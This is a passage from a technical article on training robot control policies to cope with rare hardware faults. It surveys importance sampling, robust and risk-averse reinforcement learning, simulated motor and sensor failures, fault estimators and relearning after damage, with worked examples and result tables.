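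He, Tian and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to modern robot policies in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*. They calculate that the best simulated frequency of a scenario s is proportional to P(s)‖g(s)‖, its true probability times the size of the change it produces in the policy. REASA would often simulate a severe fault that no action can prevent or soften, because such a fault accounts for a large part of the policy's value. This rule would not simulate it, because the fault produces no change in the policy.

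Nobody knows these sizes in advance, so the team trains a small network to predict which scenarios end in failure and chooses those more often. Every scenario keeps at least a small probability, which prevents infinite weights. The program then draws training examples from the collected data in proportion to P(s)/q(s), which roughly restores the true frequencies. The correction is approximate because the data are limited, and reweighting cannot restore a scenario the program never collected.

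The resulting specialist policy can perform worse in ordinary situations. He et al. therefore keep the original policy and switch to the specialist when the predicted risk is high. The table compares this system with one that trains its second policy on randomly chosen scenarios.

| Task | Failures, original policy | Failures, random scenarios | Failures, risky scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated four-legged robot on uneven ground | 0.036% | 0.034% | 0.025% |
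| Simulated arm pushed by outside forces | 5.84% | 3.27% | 2.34% |
| LIBERO, simulated arm tasks | 1.87% | 1.68% | 1.40% |
| RoboTwin, simulated two-armed tasks | 14.40% | 14.00% | 13.30% |
| Real arm picking up a banana | 11.15% | 8.53% | 3.72% |

The first two tasks used reinforcement learning, and the others imitated expert demonstrations. Five more rounds of training on risky scenarios reduced the failure rate in the second row to 2.08%. The four-legged robot's rate later fell to 0.015%, mostly because the team lowered the predicted risk at which the specialist takes over. The large improvement on the real arm is uncertain, because the 50 weighted trials contain only as much information as about 12 equally weighted ones. The team varied the terrain, outside forces and object positions, but the robots' hardware always worked. They did not test how much of the improvement came from the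 correction and how much from collecting risky scenarios.

### When nobody can raise the event rate

All these methods need control over the event rate, which a designer training on a real machine may not have. *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events* (Ecoffet, Fontbonne and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that meets possible partners one at a time and earns a reward only by cooperating with one. Most partners never cooperate. PPO, a policy-gradient method, learned much less well as willing partners became rarer. An evolution strategy, which tries many versions of the policy and favours those with the highest total reward, was unaffected.

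The comparison lengthened episodes for both methods as willing partners became rarer, so that an episode could always include about 100 of them on average. The evolution strategy is insensitive to the uneventful steps between these partners, but someone still has to simulate or wait through those steps. If one partner in a million were willing, an episode could last 100 million steps. Evolution strategies therefore do not solve the shortage of data for a radiation error that occurs once in several centuries.

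### Training without the correction

A designer can also simulate faults more often than they really occur and leave out the weights. The learner then finds the best policy for the simulated fault rate. *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026), on self-driving cars, makes the general point that training optimises the policy for whatever mix of scenarios it uses, and warns that focusing on dangerous scenarios may bias the policy towards the worst cases.

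Suppose an edge server fails in 1% of time slots, at a cost of 4,000 each time. A backup is then worth at most 40 per slot, so an operator should not pay 60 for one. If the simulator raises the failure rate to 50% without a correction, the backup appears to be worth 2,000 per slot and the policy always buys it. The correction weights each failure by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so it counts as a loss of 80. Half of the slots contain a failure, so the average loss is again 40 and the policy does not buy the backup.

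The correction matters less for behaviour after a fault the policy can detect. Once a motor has failed permanently, the best way to walk does not depend on how likely it was to fail. A robot can therefore practise with a failed motor in half of its episodes and still learn the right gait, provided its network is large enough to learn the normal gait as well. If the policy can't tell whether the motor works, it needs one gait for both cases, and the best compromise depends on the true fault rate. The two versions of Ciosek and Whiteson's mountain car differ in the same way.

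Correcting the weights can even make a policy slower to learn how to recover from a fault. When a method weights whole episodes, every action after a simulated fault gets the same small weight as the fault itself, so the policy changes little. Q-learning with a permanent fault avoids this problem, because only the step on which the motor breaks needs a small weight and the later steps count in full.

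Decisions made before the fault, such as whether to buy a backup or save the wheels for a bridge, do need the correction, and both of the correction's weights depend on ε. An error in the designer's estimate of ε therefore causes an error in the expected loss, however many faults occur in training.

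## What if nobody knows how likely the fault is?

The weights in importance sampling depend on the true fault rate. A designer who doesn't know that rate can name a range of possible rates and choose the policy that does best if the worst of them is true. In the wheels-and-tracks example, the tracks became the better choice once the chance of losing the wheels exceeded 1 in 2,000 per step. Suppose the designer knows only that this chance lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. At the top of the range, the average penalty per trip is 30 on wheels and 20 on tracks, so the robot should use the tracks. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, the average penalty on wheels would have been only 12, so guarding against the worst case adds 8 per trip.

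### The robust Bellman equation

A robust MDP applies this reasoning to every transition. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, gives each state and action a set P(s, a) of permitted transition probabilities in place of a single distribution. A policy's robust value is its expected return under the worst choice from these sets. The highest robust value satisfies

V(s) = max min Σ p(s′)[r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

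where the maximum runs over actions a and the minimum over the distributions p in P(s, a). Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, treats the problem as a game between two players, one choosing the actions and an imaginary adversary choosing the probabilities.

Iyengar (2005) notes that Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) had written down a similar equation for an aircraft routing problem, and proves that it holds under a condition called rectangularity, which means that the adversary's choice in one state, at one time, does not limit its choices anywhere else. The condition makes the equation solvable one state at a time, but it also leaves the adversary's total disruption unlimited, so a disaster at one step can be followed by another at the next.

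### When a small share of probability may go anywhere

Sometimes a designer cannot even list what a fault might do. Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, use a set for this case that contains every distribution of the form

(1 − ε)p + εq,

where p is the nominal distribution and q can be anything. It resembles the mixture that Frank and colleagues used for rare events, except that nobody has to specify what happens in the rare case. The worst q puts all its weight on the state with the lowest value, so the average next value becomes

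(1 − ε) Σ p(s′)V(s′) + ε min V,

with the minimum over the whole state space. Wang and Zou build this into Q-learning. After each observed step, the target is the reward plus γ times a mixture of the normal next value and the worst value in the table. They prove that the estimates converge to the robust values, about as fast as in ordinary Q-learning, and the learner never has to encounter a fault.

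This set covers every possible fault but barely changes what the robot does. The worst value is the same whatever the robot does next, so every action carries the same penalty. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) proves that the best robust policy is the best ordinary policy for a discount factor of γ(1 − ε), the same result as for a breakdown that happens regardless of the policy. With the can robot's numbers, ε would have to exceed 38% before the best policy changed. A robot trained this way predicts less future reward but has no particular reason to avoid the stairs.

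*On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes a narrower set, in which the stray probability can go only to neighbouring states. The worst neighbour depends on where the robot is, so standing at the top of the stairs becomes worse than standing in the middle of the room.

### Counting a single fault many times

It is easy to overstate a one-off fault with sets like these. Suppose a motor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during an episode of 1,000 steps. If the designer sets ε to 0.001 at every step, the model contains

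1,000 × 0.001 = 1

disaster per episode on average. About 63% of episodes have at least one disaster and 26% have two or more, although the robot has only one such motor to lose. The right value would be about one in a million per step.

Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, limit the adversary to a fixed number of deviations, D. The state then includes the number d that it has left, and the value of an action is the smaller of two quantities:

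- the value if this step follows the nominal model and d stays the same
- the value under the worst permitted probabilities and rewards for this step, with d reduced by one.

They tested the idea on a simulated shop that orders stock for 100 days. About ten customers come on a normal day, but on occasional rush days 20 arrive at once. A policy with D near the expected number of rushes performed about as well as the best policy for the true rush probability. Policies that planned for no rushes, or for a possible rush every day, did worse.

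Choosing D still requires a rough estimate of how often deviations occur. If they occur independently with probability 0.001 in each of 1,000 steps, then by the paper's formula a cap of six covers at least 99% of episodes. The policy must also be able to detect a deviation after it happens, so the method suits motor faults that trigger an alarm better than silent data corruption.

A cap has a further drawback for very rare faults, because the adversary can use its deviations with certainty and at the worst moment. In the wheels-and-tracks example, allowing a single wheel failure makes the robot choose the tracks, even if the real chance of a failure is one in a billion.

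### Learning caution without meeting the fault

Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, keep the probability but make the penalty depend on the robot's situation. They suppose that with probability κ a fault or an attacker takes over the next action and picks the worst one available. Q-learning then moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γ[(1 − κ) max Q(s′, b) + κ min Q(s′, b)],

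with the maximum and minimum over the actions b in the next state. They call this change to the target the κ-operator. Beside a cliff, the worst action is to step off it. In open ground, the worst action only wastes a move or two. Replacing the minimum with an average over all actions would describe a random failure instead of a hostile one.

The learner needs no examples of the fault, but it needs estimates of how bad each action is. In these experiments it got these by exploring, because one action in ten was random and some of those led over the edge. The method therefore suits a fault that swaps one available action for another, such as a scrambled command. It cannot prepare a robot for a motor fire if no action in the training environment has a similar result.

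In the team's cliff task, each move costs 1 and a fall costs 100 and returns the agent to the start. Suppose ten steps along the edge save two moves compared with a route one row further in. Ignoring the small remaining risk on the inner route, it is better when

10 × κ × 100 > 2,

or when κ exceeds about 1 in 500. In a second task, two agents jointly steered a robot around puddles. Ordinary Q-learning found a path of six moves. With κ = 0.01, the path still had six moves but kept further from the puddles, and with κ = 0.1 it had eight. The middle result is useful for very rare faults. When two routes cost the same, even a tiny κ favours the safer one, and the extra safety is free.

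The team trained all methods without attacks, then tested them with attack probabilities between 0.001 and 0.2 per state, setting κ to the true probability. In the puddle task, the κ version of Q-learning did best over the whole range. In the cliff task, the κ methods were sometimes no better than SARSA or its variant Expected SARSA. Both account for the agent's random exploration, so they already learn to avoid the edge.

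A further test kept κ at 0.1 while the true probability varied from 0.025 to 0.2. The κ methods still beat the others in most cases, even when κ was four times too high or half the true value. An engineer who doesn't know whether a fault occurs once in a thousand steps or once in a billion could be wrong by a factor of a million. Klima and colleagues also prove that the method converges to the ordinary optimal values as κ goes to zero, so a very small κ adds very little caution when the safer action earns less reward in normal operation.

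### Training against a hostile motor

The cliff and puddle tasks have a few discrete actions, while a walking robot sends continuous torques to its motors. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, train two networks at once, one to control the robot and one to interfere with it. They define two kinds of interference. In the probabilistic version, the adversary's action b replaces the policy's action a with probability ε. In the noisy version, the robot always executes the mixture

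(1 − ε)a + εb.

Both versions modify the action. The probabilistic version resembles a sudden push or a momentary loss of control, and the noisy version resembles a constant opposing force or a heavier robot. The noisy version also covers a slightly weak motor. If b is zero torque and ε is 0.1, every motor delivers 90% of its command. A dead motor is outside this range because it delivers nothing at every step while the others work normally. Training with randomly varied motor strength would average over the possible strengths, whereas here the adversary looks for the most damaging one.

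The team trained robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator and tested them with random actions and with body masses not used in training. Both versions beat ordinary training in most tasks. For the one-legged Hopper, the probabilistic version worked best with ε between 0.1 and 0.15. No designer would expect a real motor to misbehave on one step in ten, so ε is a training setting here, not an estimate of a fault rate.

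The robots also usually performed better than ordinarily trained ones when nothing disturbed them. Preparing for faults can't improve on the best possible policy for ordinary conditions, but ordinary training had evidently not found that policy. Part of the gain came from exploration. On Hopper, the probabilistic adversary produced enough variety for the method to beat the baseline with no other exploration noise.

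On a pole-balancing task, the probabilistic version did worse than ordinary training. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the adversary was too strong for the policy to learn the task, or that settings tuned on Hopper did not suit the task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes similar caution in walking robots trained with an earlier method that used a learned adversary. These robots kept their centre of gravity lower. According to the survey, the method has no formal guarantee of robustness.

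### The average of the worst episodes

Another way to be cautious is to judge a policy by its bad episodes. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes. At α = 0.05, the learner ignores the best 95% and improves the average of the rest.

Averaging over only the worst share α of episodes gives each of them 1/α times its weight in the ordinary average. An event with probability p therefore has a weight of at most p/α. At α = 0.05, the factor is 20, so an event with a probability of one in ten million has at most the weight that a one-in-500,000 event has in the ordinary average.

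Suppose the worst 5% of ordinary episodes have an average return of 60, and the rare event brings a return of −10,000. Including the event lowers the CVaR by about

0.000002 × 10,060 ≈ 0.02,

to 59.98. The policy will mostly learn to do better on ordinary bad days. To give the event a dominant weight, the designer would have to set α near one in ten million, which requires knowing roughly how likely the event is. Estimating the average of such a small share would also take many times ten million episodes, unless the simulator produces the event more often and corrects for it.

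CVaR works better for common faults. The robots in the 96-robot fleet had about one fault per 35 hours. If one-hour episodes with a fault are the worst ones, they make up 57% of the worst 5%, so they strongly affect a policy trained on the average of that 5%.

A risk measure can also apply to uncertainty about the fault rate. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, treat the unknown transition probabilities as random and apply a risk measure to the resulting return. Suppose a designer gives a 90% chance that the wheels fail once in 100,000 steps and a 10% chance that they fail once in 500. The expected cost of a trip on wheels is then 10.2 or 49.7, with an average of 14.2, which is less than the 20 for tracks. But in the worst 5% of the designer's beliefs, the expected cost on wheels is always 49.7, so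 a CVaR over these expected costs favours the tracks. The factor of 20 applies here to the possibility that the wheels are unreliable, which is not rare because the designer gives it a 10% chance.

### Limits on the probability of failure

Safety requirements often take the form of a limit: maximise the return, provided that the probability of failure is at most d. A standard method gives each failure a price λ and maximises

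expected return − λ × probability of failure.

The learner raises λ while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it toward zero otherwise. If the limit is 1 in 1,000 and the fault has a probability of 1 in 10 million, every policy meets the limit, so λ falls to zero and the learner finds the same policy as in the nominal model. A limit near 1 in 10 million would have an effect, but the learner would then need to distinguish policies just above the limit from those just below it.

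A limit on the chance of failure also doesn't reflect how bad a failure is. In the wheels-and-tracks example, suppose the robot is allowed to lose its wheels before the bridge on at most 1% of trips. If the chance of failure is 1 in 1,000 per step, ten steps on wheels carry a risk of 0.996%, so the wheels are permitted even though their average cost is 30, compared with 20 for the tracks.

*Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) combines constraints with worst-case probabilities. When a small share of the probability can move to any state and the model includes a failure state with a value of zero, the worst-case calculation again reduces to an ordinary one with a smaller discount factor.

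### Can better data reduce the caution?

Robust methods plan for the worst case within a chosen set of possible conditions. Critics say this wastes performance, while defenders blame badly chosen sets. According to *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026), a set that is too large leads to overly pessimistic decisions, and one that is too small may exclude what actually happens.

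The shape of the set matters as much as its size. Many methods permit every distribution within a distance δ of the nominal one, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Under the usual definition, making an event of probability p certain takes a distance of log(1/p), or 13.8 for a one-in-a-million event. A distance of only 0.01 is enough to raise that event's probability to about 1 in 640 at every step. But if the designer leaves a fault such as a dead motor out of the nominal simulator, a KL set gives no protection against it at any finite δ, because the set can only reweight outcomes that the simulator already contains.

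Data requirements are less of an obstacle than they used to be. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) proves that when δ, the radius of the uncertainty set, is small enough, robust learning needs samples of the same order as ordinary learning. Once δ reaches log(1/p), where p is the probability of the least likely transition, the problem becomes planning for the worst possible path.

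*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) gives the best evidence that sets can shrink without new data. Earlier methods estimated most transition probabilities separately, so the ranges were wide for places the robot seldom visited. But the same component often causes failures in many places. In one example, a Mars rover receives commands over unreliable satellite channels. Its chance of receiving a command depends on its position, in a known way, and on the reliability of the channels, which is unknown but the same everywhere. Each attempt to communicate therefore provides information about the chance of success at every other position.

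Using separate ranges, 100,000 simulated runs placed a good policy's probability of success between 0 and 0.797, with 99.9% confidence. Using the shared reliabilities, the same runs narrowed this to between 0.488 and 0.515 at the same confidence level, and the computation took 115 seconds instead of 92. The method also provides a check on the assumed structure, which is probably wrong if no set of reliabilities fits all the data.

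The same approach should suit a motor that has one failure rate across a whole map. It is computationally harder, though, because shared causes break rectangularity, the property that lets the adversary choose separately in each state. *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2025) shows that only uncertainty sets with this property are tractable in full generality. Schnitzer and colleagues instead solve slightly larger sets that are rectangular. The tightest of these exceeded the two-hour time limit on the rover.

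*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead proposes learning uncertainty sets that are wide where data are scarce and narrow where data are plentiful. A robot has the least data on the states that follow a fault, so this method would make it cautious roughly where caution is needed, though also in unusual but harmless situations.

None of these methods can make up for missing data about a fault. About 6,000 steps without a wheel failure would bring the top of a 95% range for the failure rate down to 1 in 2,000, low enough to justify using the wheels. Bringing it down to one in a billion would take about three billion steps without a failure. Physical tests can sometimes provide the evidence faster. The Edge TPU was tested in a neutron beam, so its radiation error rate is much less uncertain than the failure rate of a new robot's knee.

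## How are broken motors, joints and sensors put into robot training?

A new robot has no record of knee failures, and designers who train with faults usually work without such records. They switch off the simulated knee motor in a large share of episodes so that the policy practises walking without it. This is a form of domain randomisation, which means training a policy in many randomly varied versions of a simulator so that it works in all of them.

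### Breaking a part in the simulator

The policy of a legged robot typically outputs a target angle q* for each joint, about 50 times a second. A simple controller converts the target into a torque, or turning force:

τ = K(q* − q) − Dv,

where q is the joint's current angle, v is its speed, and K and D are fixed numbers. The usual way to weaken the motor is to multiply τ by a factor k between 0 and 1. At k = 1 the motor is healthy, and at k = 0 the joint swings freely. Zhong, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *FT-WBC*, use this model for a Unitree Go2, a robot the size of a dog, with an arm on its back. Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, use it for Kyon, a four-legged robot that weighs 68 kg. You, Shamsi and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation*,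 scale the motor's maximum torque instead. A motor limited to 20% of its maximum still follows gentle commands normally and falls short only under load.

*Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, introduced earlier, multiplies the policy's action by the joint's health value h. For its legged robots, the action a is an offset from a default angle q₀, so the target becomes

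q* = q₀ + s·h·a,

with a fixed scale s. At h = 0 the target is q₀, and the controller still pulls the joint there at full strength. The joint then behaves more like one stuck in its default position than one with a dead motor, and the leg can still carry weight.

Zhong and colleagues lock a joint by restricting its target to within 0.05 radians (about 3°) of a fixed angle. The motor holds the joint in place, so a strong push could still move it. *CAPABLE* (Khoshnazar, Dehghani Tezerjani and colleagues, 2026) fixes the joint itself in the physics engine. *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Schoepp, Taghian and colleagues, 2024) simulates a partial jam by narrowing a hip's range of motion from 60° to 10°.

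A failed sensor can return nothing or keep returning an old value. *Learning Locomotion on Discrete Terrain via Minimal Proximity Sensing* (2026) simulates missing readings from distance sensors on a robot's feet by setting a random fraction to zero, and also delays the readings by a few steps. Schoepp and colleagues freeze a shoulder sensor at −1.5 radians. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) describes tests of a robot arm with black camera images and with frozen ones. Frozen images are harder to recognise as a fault than black ones because they look like valid pictures of a still scene.

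Sensor loss gets less attention than motor failure. *MEMBOT* (2025) notes that only a few studies have made it their main subject. *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (Shikada, Osamura and colleagues, 2026) used a two-armed robot that had learned from demonstrations, not rewards. When the camera input dropped out in 10% of the policy's planning steps, successes fell from 14 out of 30 to 2 out of 30. The team then trained a policy while blanking out whichever sense it relied on most, and this policy succeeded 15 times out of 30 despite the dropouts. When they blanked out a randomly chosen sense during training instead, the robot failed at many tasks even when its cameras worked.

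### How often the simulator breaks something

A training program also has to set which part fails, when, and how badly. The table compares five designs, including the one in *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (Turrisi, Pali and colleagues, 2026).

| Work | Robot | Share of training without a fault | Faults in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Go2 with an arm | 5% of episodes | All three motors of one leg, at 0–25% of normal torque |
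| Khoshnazar and colleagues | Panda arm | 10% of samples | One locked joint |
| Turrisi and colleagues | Go2 | about 25% of robots | One front leg, one hind leg or both hind legs |
| You and colleagues | Go1, a similar robot | 30% of episodes | Two joints, either weak (5–20%) or dead |
| Gravina and colleagues | Kyon | The part of each episode before the fault | One random motor, from a random moment onwards |

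The 0.95 fault probability for the Go2 with an arm most likely applies to all episodes. Zhong and colleagues write in their appendix that "a faulty episode impairs all three joints of one leg" with probability 0.95, which could mean 95% of only the episodes already chosen to be faulty. But their list of training settings gives 0.95 as the fault probability per episode, and they give no other probability for making an episode faulty.

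Real robots break far less often than this. The fleet of 96 robots described earlier had about one local fault per robot every 35 hours, or one every 6,300 episodes at the 20-second episode length that Zhong and colleagues use. Their simulator produces faults about 6,000 times as often. They chose the frequency to give the policy enough practice, and none of the five designs takes its frequencies from reliability data. Test results on simulated faults therefore show only how a robot performs once a fault has occurred. If a robot stays upright in 81% of tests with a dead motor, about one such failure in five ends in a fall, but that figure doesn't show how often the robot will fall in use.

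Designers also choose how severe a fault should be for the robot to learn from it. *A Study of the Efficacy of Generative Flow Networks for Robotics* (2025) describes a search for fault settings that would clearly hurt a simulated arm's performance but still let it learn. For the damaged motor, the search ended at half the normal power. Khoshnazar and colleagues give the arm more practice with the faults that most reduce its success rate, but leave out any fault under which it never succeeds.

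A fault curriculum starts with mild faults and makes them worse as the policy improves. Without one, a robot that falls as soon as its knee motor dies has little chance to discover what works. In the program for Kyon, each motor fault starts at k = 0.25. Each time the robot follows its speed commands well enough and does not fall, k drops by 0.0125 for the next episode, so it takes 20 successes to reach a dead motor (k = 0). Zhong and colleagues instead use a fixed schedule that raises the share of nearly dead motors from zero to 30% early in training, because drawing k evenly between 0 and 0.25 would produce too few of them.

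### Inferring the fault from recent movements

A simulator has a record of which motor is weakened, but a real robot usually has to infer this from its sensors. Gravina and colleagues train two networks together so that the robot can do so. The critic estimates the value function and is used only during training. It receives the simulator's full information, including which joint is faulty, and compresses it into 32 numbers. The actor, which controls the robot, learns to reproduce these numbers from its last three observations.

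A short history of observations is enough because a weak motor can be detected quickly when the joint does not move as the policy commanded. A single observation contains the joint's angle but not how it has changed. Adding a second observation brought the largest improvement, and longer histories added little.

The team tested the method on 1,024 simulated robots, each of which lost power in a random joint after five seconds. Of the policies compared, it performed closest to one with direct access to the fault information, and knee faults were generally the hardest. Kyon's policy also controls its own stepping frequency, because a heavy robot can't recover with quick corrective steps as a light one can. After a knee fault, the simulated robot walked on three legs, more smoothly than with a version of the policy that lacked this control. The real robot kept walking on flat ground when its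 rear left knee lost power, but this was a demonstration with no reported number of trials. All the policies compared had trained with faults, and the tests measured only what happened after a fault, so they don't show how much fault training helps or how much it worsens the performance of a healthy robot.

Zhong and colleagues use an explicit fault estimator. It takes the last five observations, which cover a tenth of a second, and outputs a fault probability for each of the 12 leg joints. In a simulated test, it converged on the correct joint within about 0.05 seconds. A second module uses these probabilities to limit how far the body tilts. The robot would normally lean to the front right to reach an object there, but it would fall over if its front right leg had failed.

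The baseline, Robo-Duet, is an earlier controller for the same type of robot and has no mechanism for handling faults. The table gives the share of simulated runs in which the robot stayed upright, averaged over six joints that failed one at a time.

| Fault | Robo-Duet | Without the estimator | Without the tilt module | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor at 10% of torque | 38% | 68% | 90% | 92% |
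| Dead motor | 29% | 53% | 70% | 81% |
| Locked joint | 56% | 76% | 87% | 91% |

The version without the estimator also trained with faults. Its tilt module received the true fault from the simulator, but its leg policy had no estimate of which joint was faulty. This version stayed upright 20 to 30 percentage points more often than Robo-Duet. The full system, whose leg policy has the estimate, did so another 15 to 28 points more often.

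The team also ran 180 trials on a real robot, which had to pick an object off the floor and place it on a table. With a weak motor, the robot stayed upright in 59 of 60 trials and placed the object in 53. With a dead motor, it stayed upright in 55 of 60 and placed the object in 47. With a locked joint, the figures were 50 and 39 of 60. The team did not test Robo-Duet in these trials. Zhong and colleagues also report no results for a healthy robot, which a buyer would most want to see because only 5% of training episodes were fault-free.

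### Separate experts and joint health

Walking on four legs and dragging the body along with two are very different skills, and one network may struggle to learn both. Turrisi and colleagues use a separate expert network for each of their four conditions. A fault detector, trained on labels from the simulator, selects the expert.

With every fault, a policy split into expert networks earned higher rewards than a single network trained by PPO on the same conditions. The advantage was largest when both hind legs had failed. Experts with 32 units per layer did about as well as a single network with 128 units per layer. With no fault, the two designs performed about equally, so splitting the policy did not hurt normal walking. This does not show that training with faults left normal walking unharmed, because the single network had trained with faults too. On hardware, a Go2 quadruped crossed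 rocky ground on all four legs, dragged itself over flat ground with its forelegs, and crossed the rocks again on three legs.

Each expert learns only from robots with its own fault, so the training data must grow with the number of faults. Turrisi and colleagues simulated about 4,096 robots per condition. At that rate, covering the healthy robot, each of 12 single dead motors and each of the 66 possible pairs would take 79 experts and about 324,000 simulated robots.

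If each joint's health is a continuous value, one policy can respond to any combination of the 12 values, so there is no need for a separate policy for each combination. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning* uses a network to estimate these values from the last ten observations and actions. It compares this method with a policy trained without faults and with one trained on the same faults but without a health estimate.

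| Simulated task, with degraded joints | Trained without faults | Trained with faults, no health estimate | With health estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go2 on flat ground (return) | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Cassie, a two-legged robot, on flat ground (return) | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Walker, a flat two-legged figure, walking (return) | 633 | 642 | 776 |
| Panda arm stacking a cube (success) | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |

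Training with faults helped little on its own in these experiments, and it did not help in the stacking task. But the policy trained this way lacked both the health value for each joint and the ten-step history, so the comparison does not separate their benefits. A policy given a single health value for the whole robot achieved 82% of the full method's performance, which suggests that knowing which joint is weak matters. All of these results come from simulation and exclude healthy robots.

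### What fault training costs a healthy robot

You et al. measured this drawback directly using two types of network, a plain one and one that passed information between joints, limbs and body according to the robot's structure. They trained each type once without faults and once with the mixture in the table above, then tested both versions on healthy robots and on robots with pairs of faulty joints that had not failed together in training.

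| Network and training | Return, healthy robot | Return, two faulty joints | Stayed upright with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, without faults | 33.9 | 16.9 | 69% |
| Plain, with faults | 24.9 | 20.0 | 88% |
| Structured, without faults | 32.6 | 15.6 | 60% |
| Structured, with faults | 27.2 | 22.4 | 94% |

Training with faults lowered the plain network's return on a healthy robot by 27%. No healthy robot fell, but the error in following speed commands became about six times as large. The structured network's return dropped by 17%.

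These figures make it possible to calculate when fault training is worthwhile. Let f be the share of episodes in which two joints are faulty. For the plain network, fault training gains 3.1 points in those episodes and loses 9.0 in the others, so it raises the average return only if

3.1f > 9.0(1 − f),

or when f exceeds about 75%. Choosing the fault-trained structured network over the plain network trained without faults pays off above about 55%. A robot that has a fault every 35 hours and spends an hour waiting for repair is faulty about 3% of the time. The return does not include the price of a broken robot, however, and a high enough price for each fall would justify fault training at much lower values of f.

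Much of this loss may be avoidable. These policies receive only the current readings and the previous action, so they may be unable to tell whether a motor has failed and may have settled on a compromise gait. A robot that could detect faults perfectly could use the plain network trained without faults until a motor failed, for a return of 33.9, and then switch to the structured network trained with faults, for a return of 22.4.

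Khoshnazar and colleagues use a related design for a robot arm. They leave a large pretrained policy unchanged and add a small second network that adjusts its commands, which range from −1 to 1, by at most 0.1. The arm performed the same as before when it had no fault. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) describes a correction that stays inactive until the robot has performed poorly for some time.

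### Learning again after the fault

A robot can also train without faults and resume learning when something breaks. Schoepp and colleagues tested this with PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC) on two simulated robots, a four-legged one called Ant and an arm. After normal training, they introduced one of six faults: a restricted hip, a restricted ankle, two kinds of broken leg, a slipping elbow or a frozen shoulder sensor. They then compared keeping what the algorithm had learned with discarding it.

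For PPO, keeping the old network was usually best. Across the faults tested on the Ant, its average return ranged from 934 to 2,919 immediately after the fault and from 3,006 to 4,681 after another 300,000 steps. The exception was the frozen sensor, where the old policy relied on a reading that had become meaningless and starting again with a new network worked better. SAC generally learned fastest on the Ant when it started from scratch. Keeping its old network but deleting its stored experience was particularly harmful.

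The paper's abstract describes this adaptation as "occurring within minutes", but this refers to computing time. Three million steps of PPO took 30 minutes to compute, while one million steps of SAC took 2.4 hours. The standard Ant takes 20 steps per simulated second, so three million steps correspond to about 42 hours of walking, and the first 300,000 to about four hours. A real robot would spend that time experimenting with a broken leg and might break another leg. Schoepp and colleagues leave safety during adaptation as an open problem and assume that something else has detected the fault.

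Newer methods need less time to recover from faults. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) uses a learned model of the robot both to detect damage and to recover from it. When the gear ratio of one joint in a simulated walker was halved, a much milder fault than a dead motor, most measures were approaching their old values within 10,000 steps, or two minutes of simulated time.

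| | Training with faults beforehand | Learning after the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | Less than a second | Minutes to days of movement |
| Data | Billions of simulated steps | Thousands to millions of steps on the damaged robot |
| Detection | Learned from labels in the simulator | A separate alarm, or a model that notices the change |
| Healthy robot | May perform worse | Unaffected |
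| Faults nobody foresaw | Covered if they resemble trained ones | Covered if the robot can still do the task |

Simulation makes the billions of training steps manageable. Zhong and colleagues' training amounts to about five years of robot time, but a graphics card simulates 4,096 robots at once and none of them needs repair. A walking robot whose knee fails in mid-stride has to respond before it hits the ground, so it cannot rely on learning after the fault. Relearning suits a machine that can stop safely and that nobody can repair soon. Schoepp (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Algorithmic Adaptation to Machine Hardware Faults*, suggests space and disaster zones as examples of where such machines work.

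### Faults that were never trained

Training cannot include every fault, so policies need to handle some they have never practiced. The best evidence for a joint that never failed in training comes from Khoshnazar and colleagues, who trained a correction network with locks on four of a robot arm's seven joints. The network applies the same weights to each joint's recent commands and movements, so a pattern learned on one joint also applies to the others. When a joint outside those four locked, success over 28 simulated tasks rose from 24.8% with the uncorrected policy to 59.3%. A network of the same size that processed all the joints' history together reached about 42%. Results were similar when the team held out other joints in turn, and a real arm also recovered when software locked its joints. Without retraining, the team also tested five other faults on the held-out joint, including friction,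 partial power loss and a lock that began late. The correction carried over to some but not all of them.

The pairs of faulty joints in You and colleagues' tests were less unfamiliar. Training included 44 of the 66 possible pairs, and each joint could fail there as part of other pairs, so only the combinations in the tests were new.

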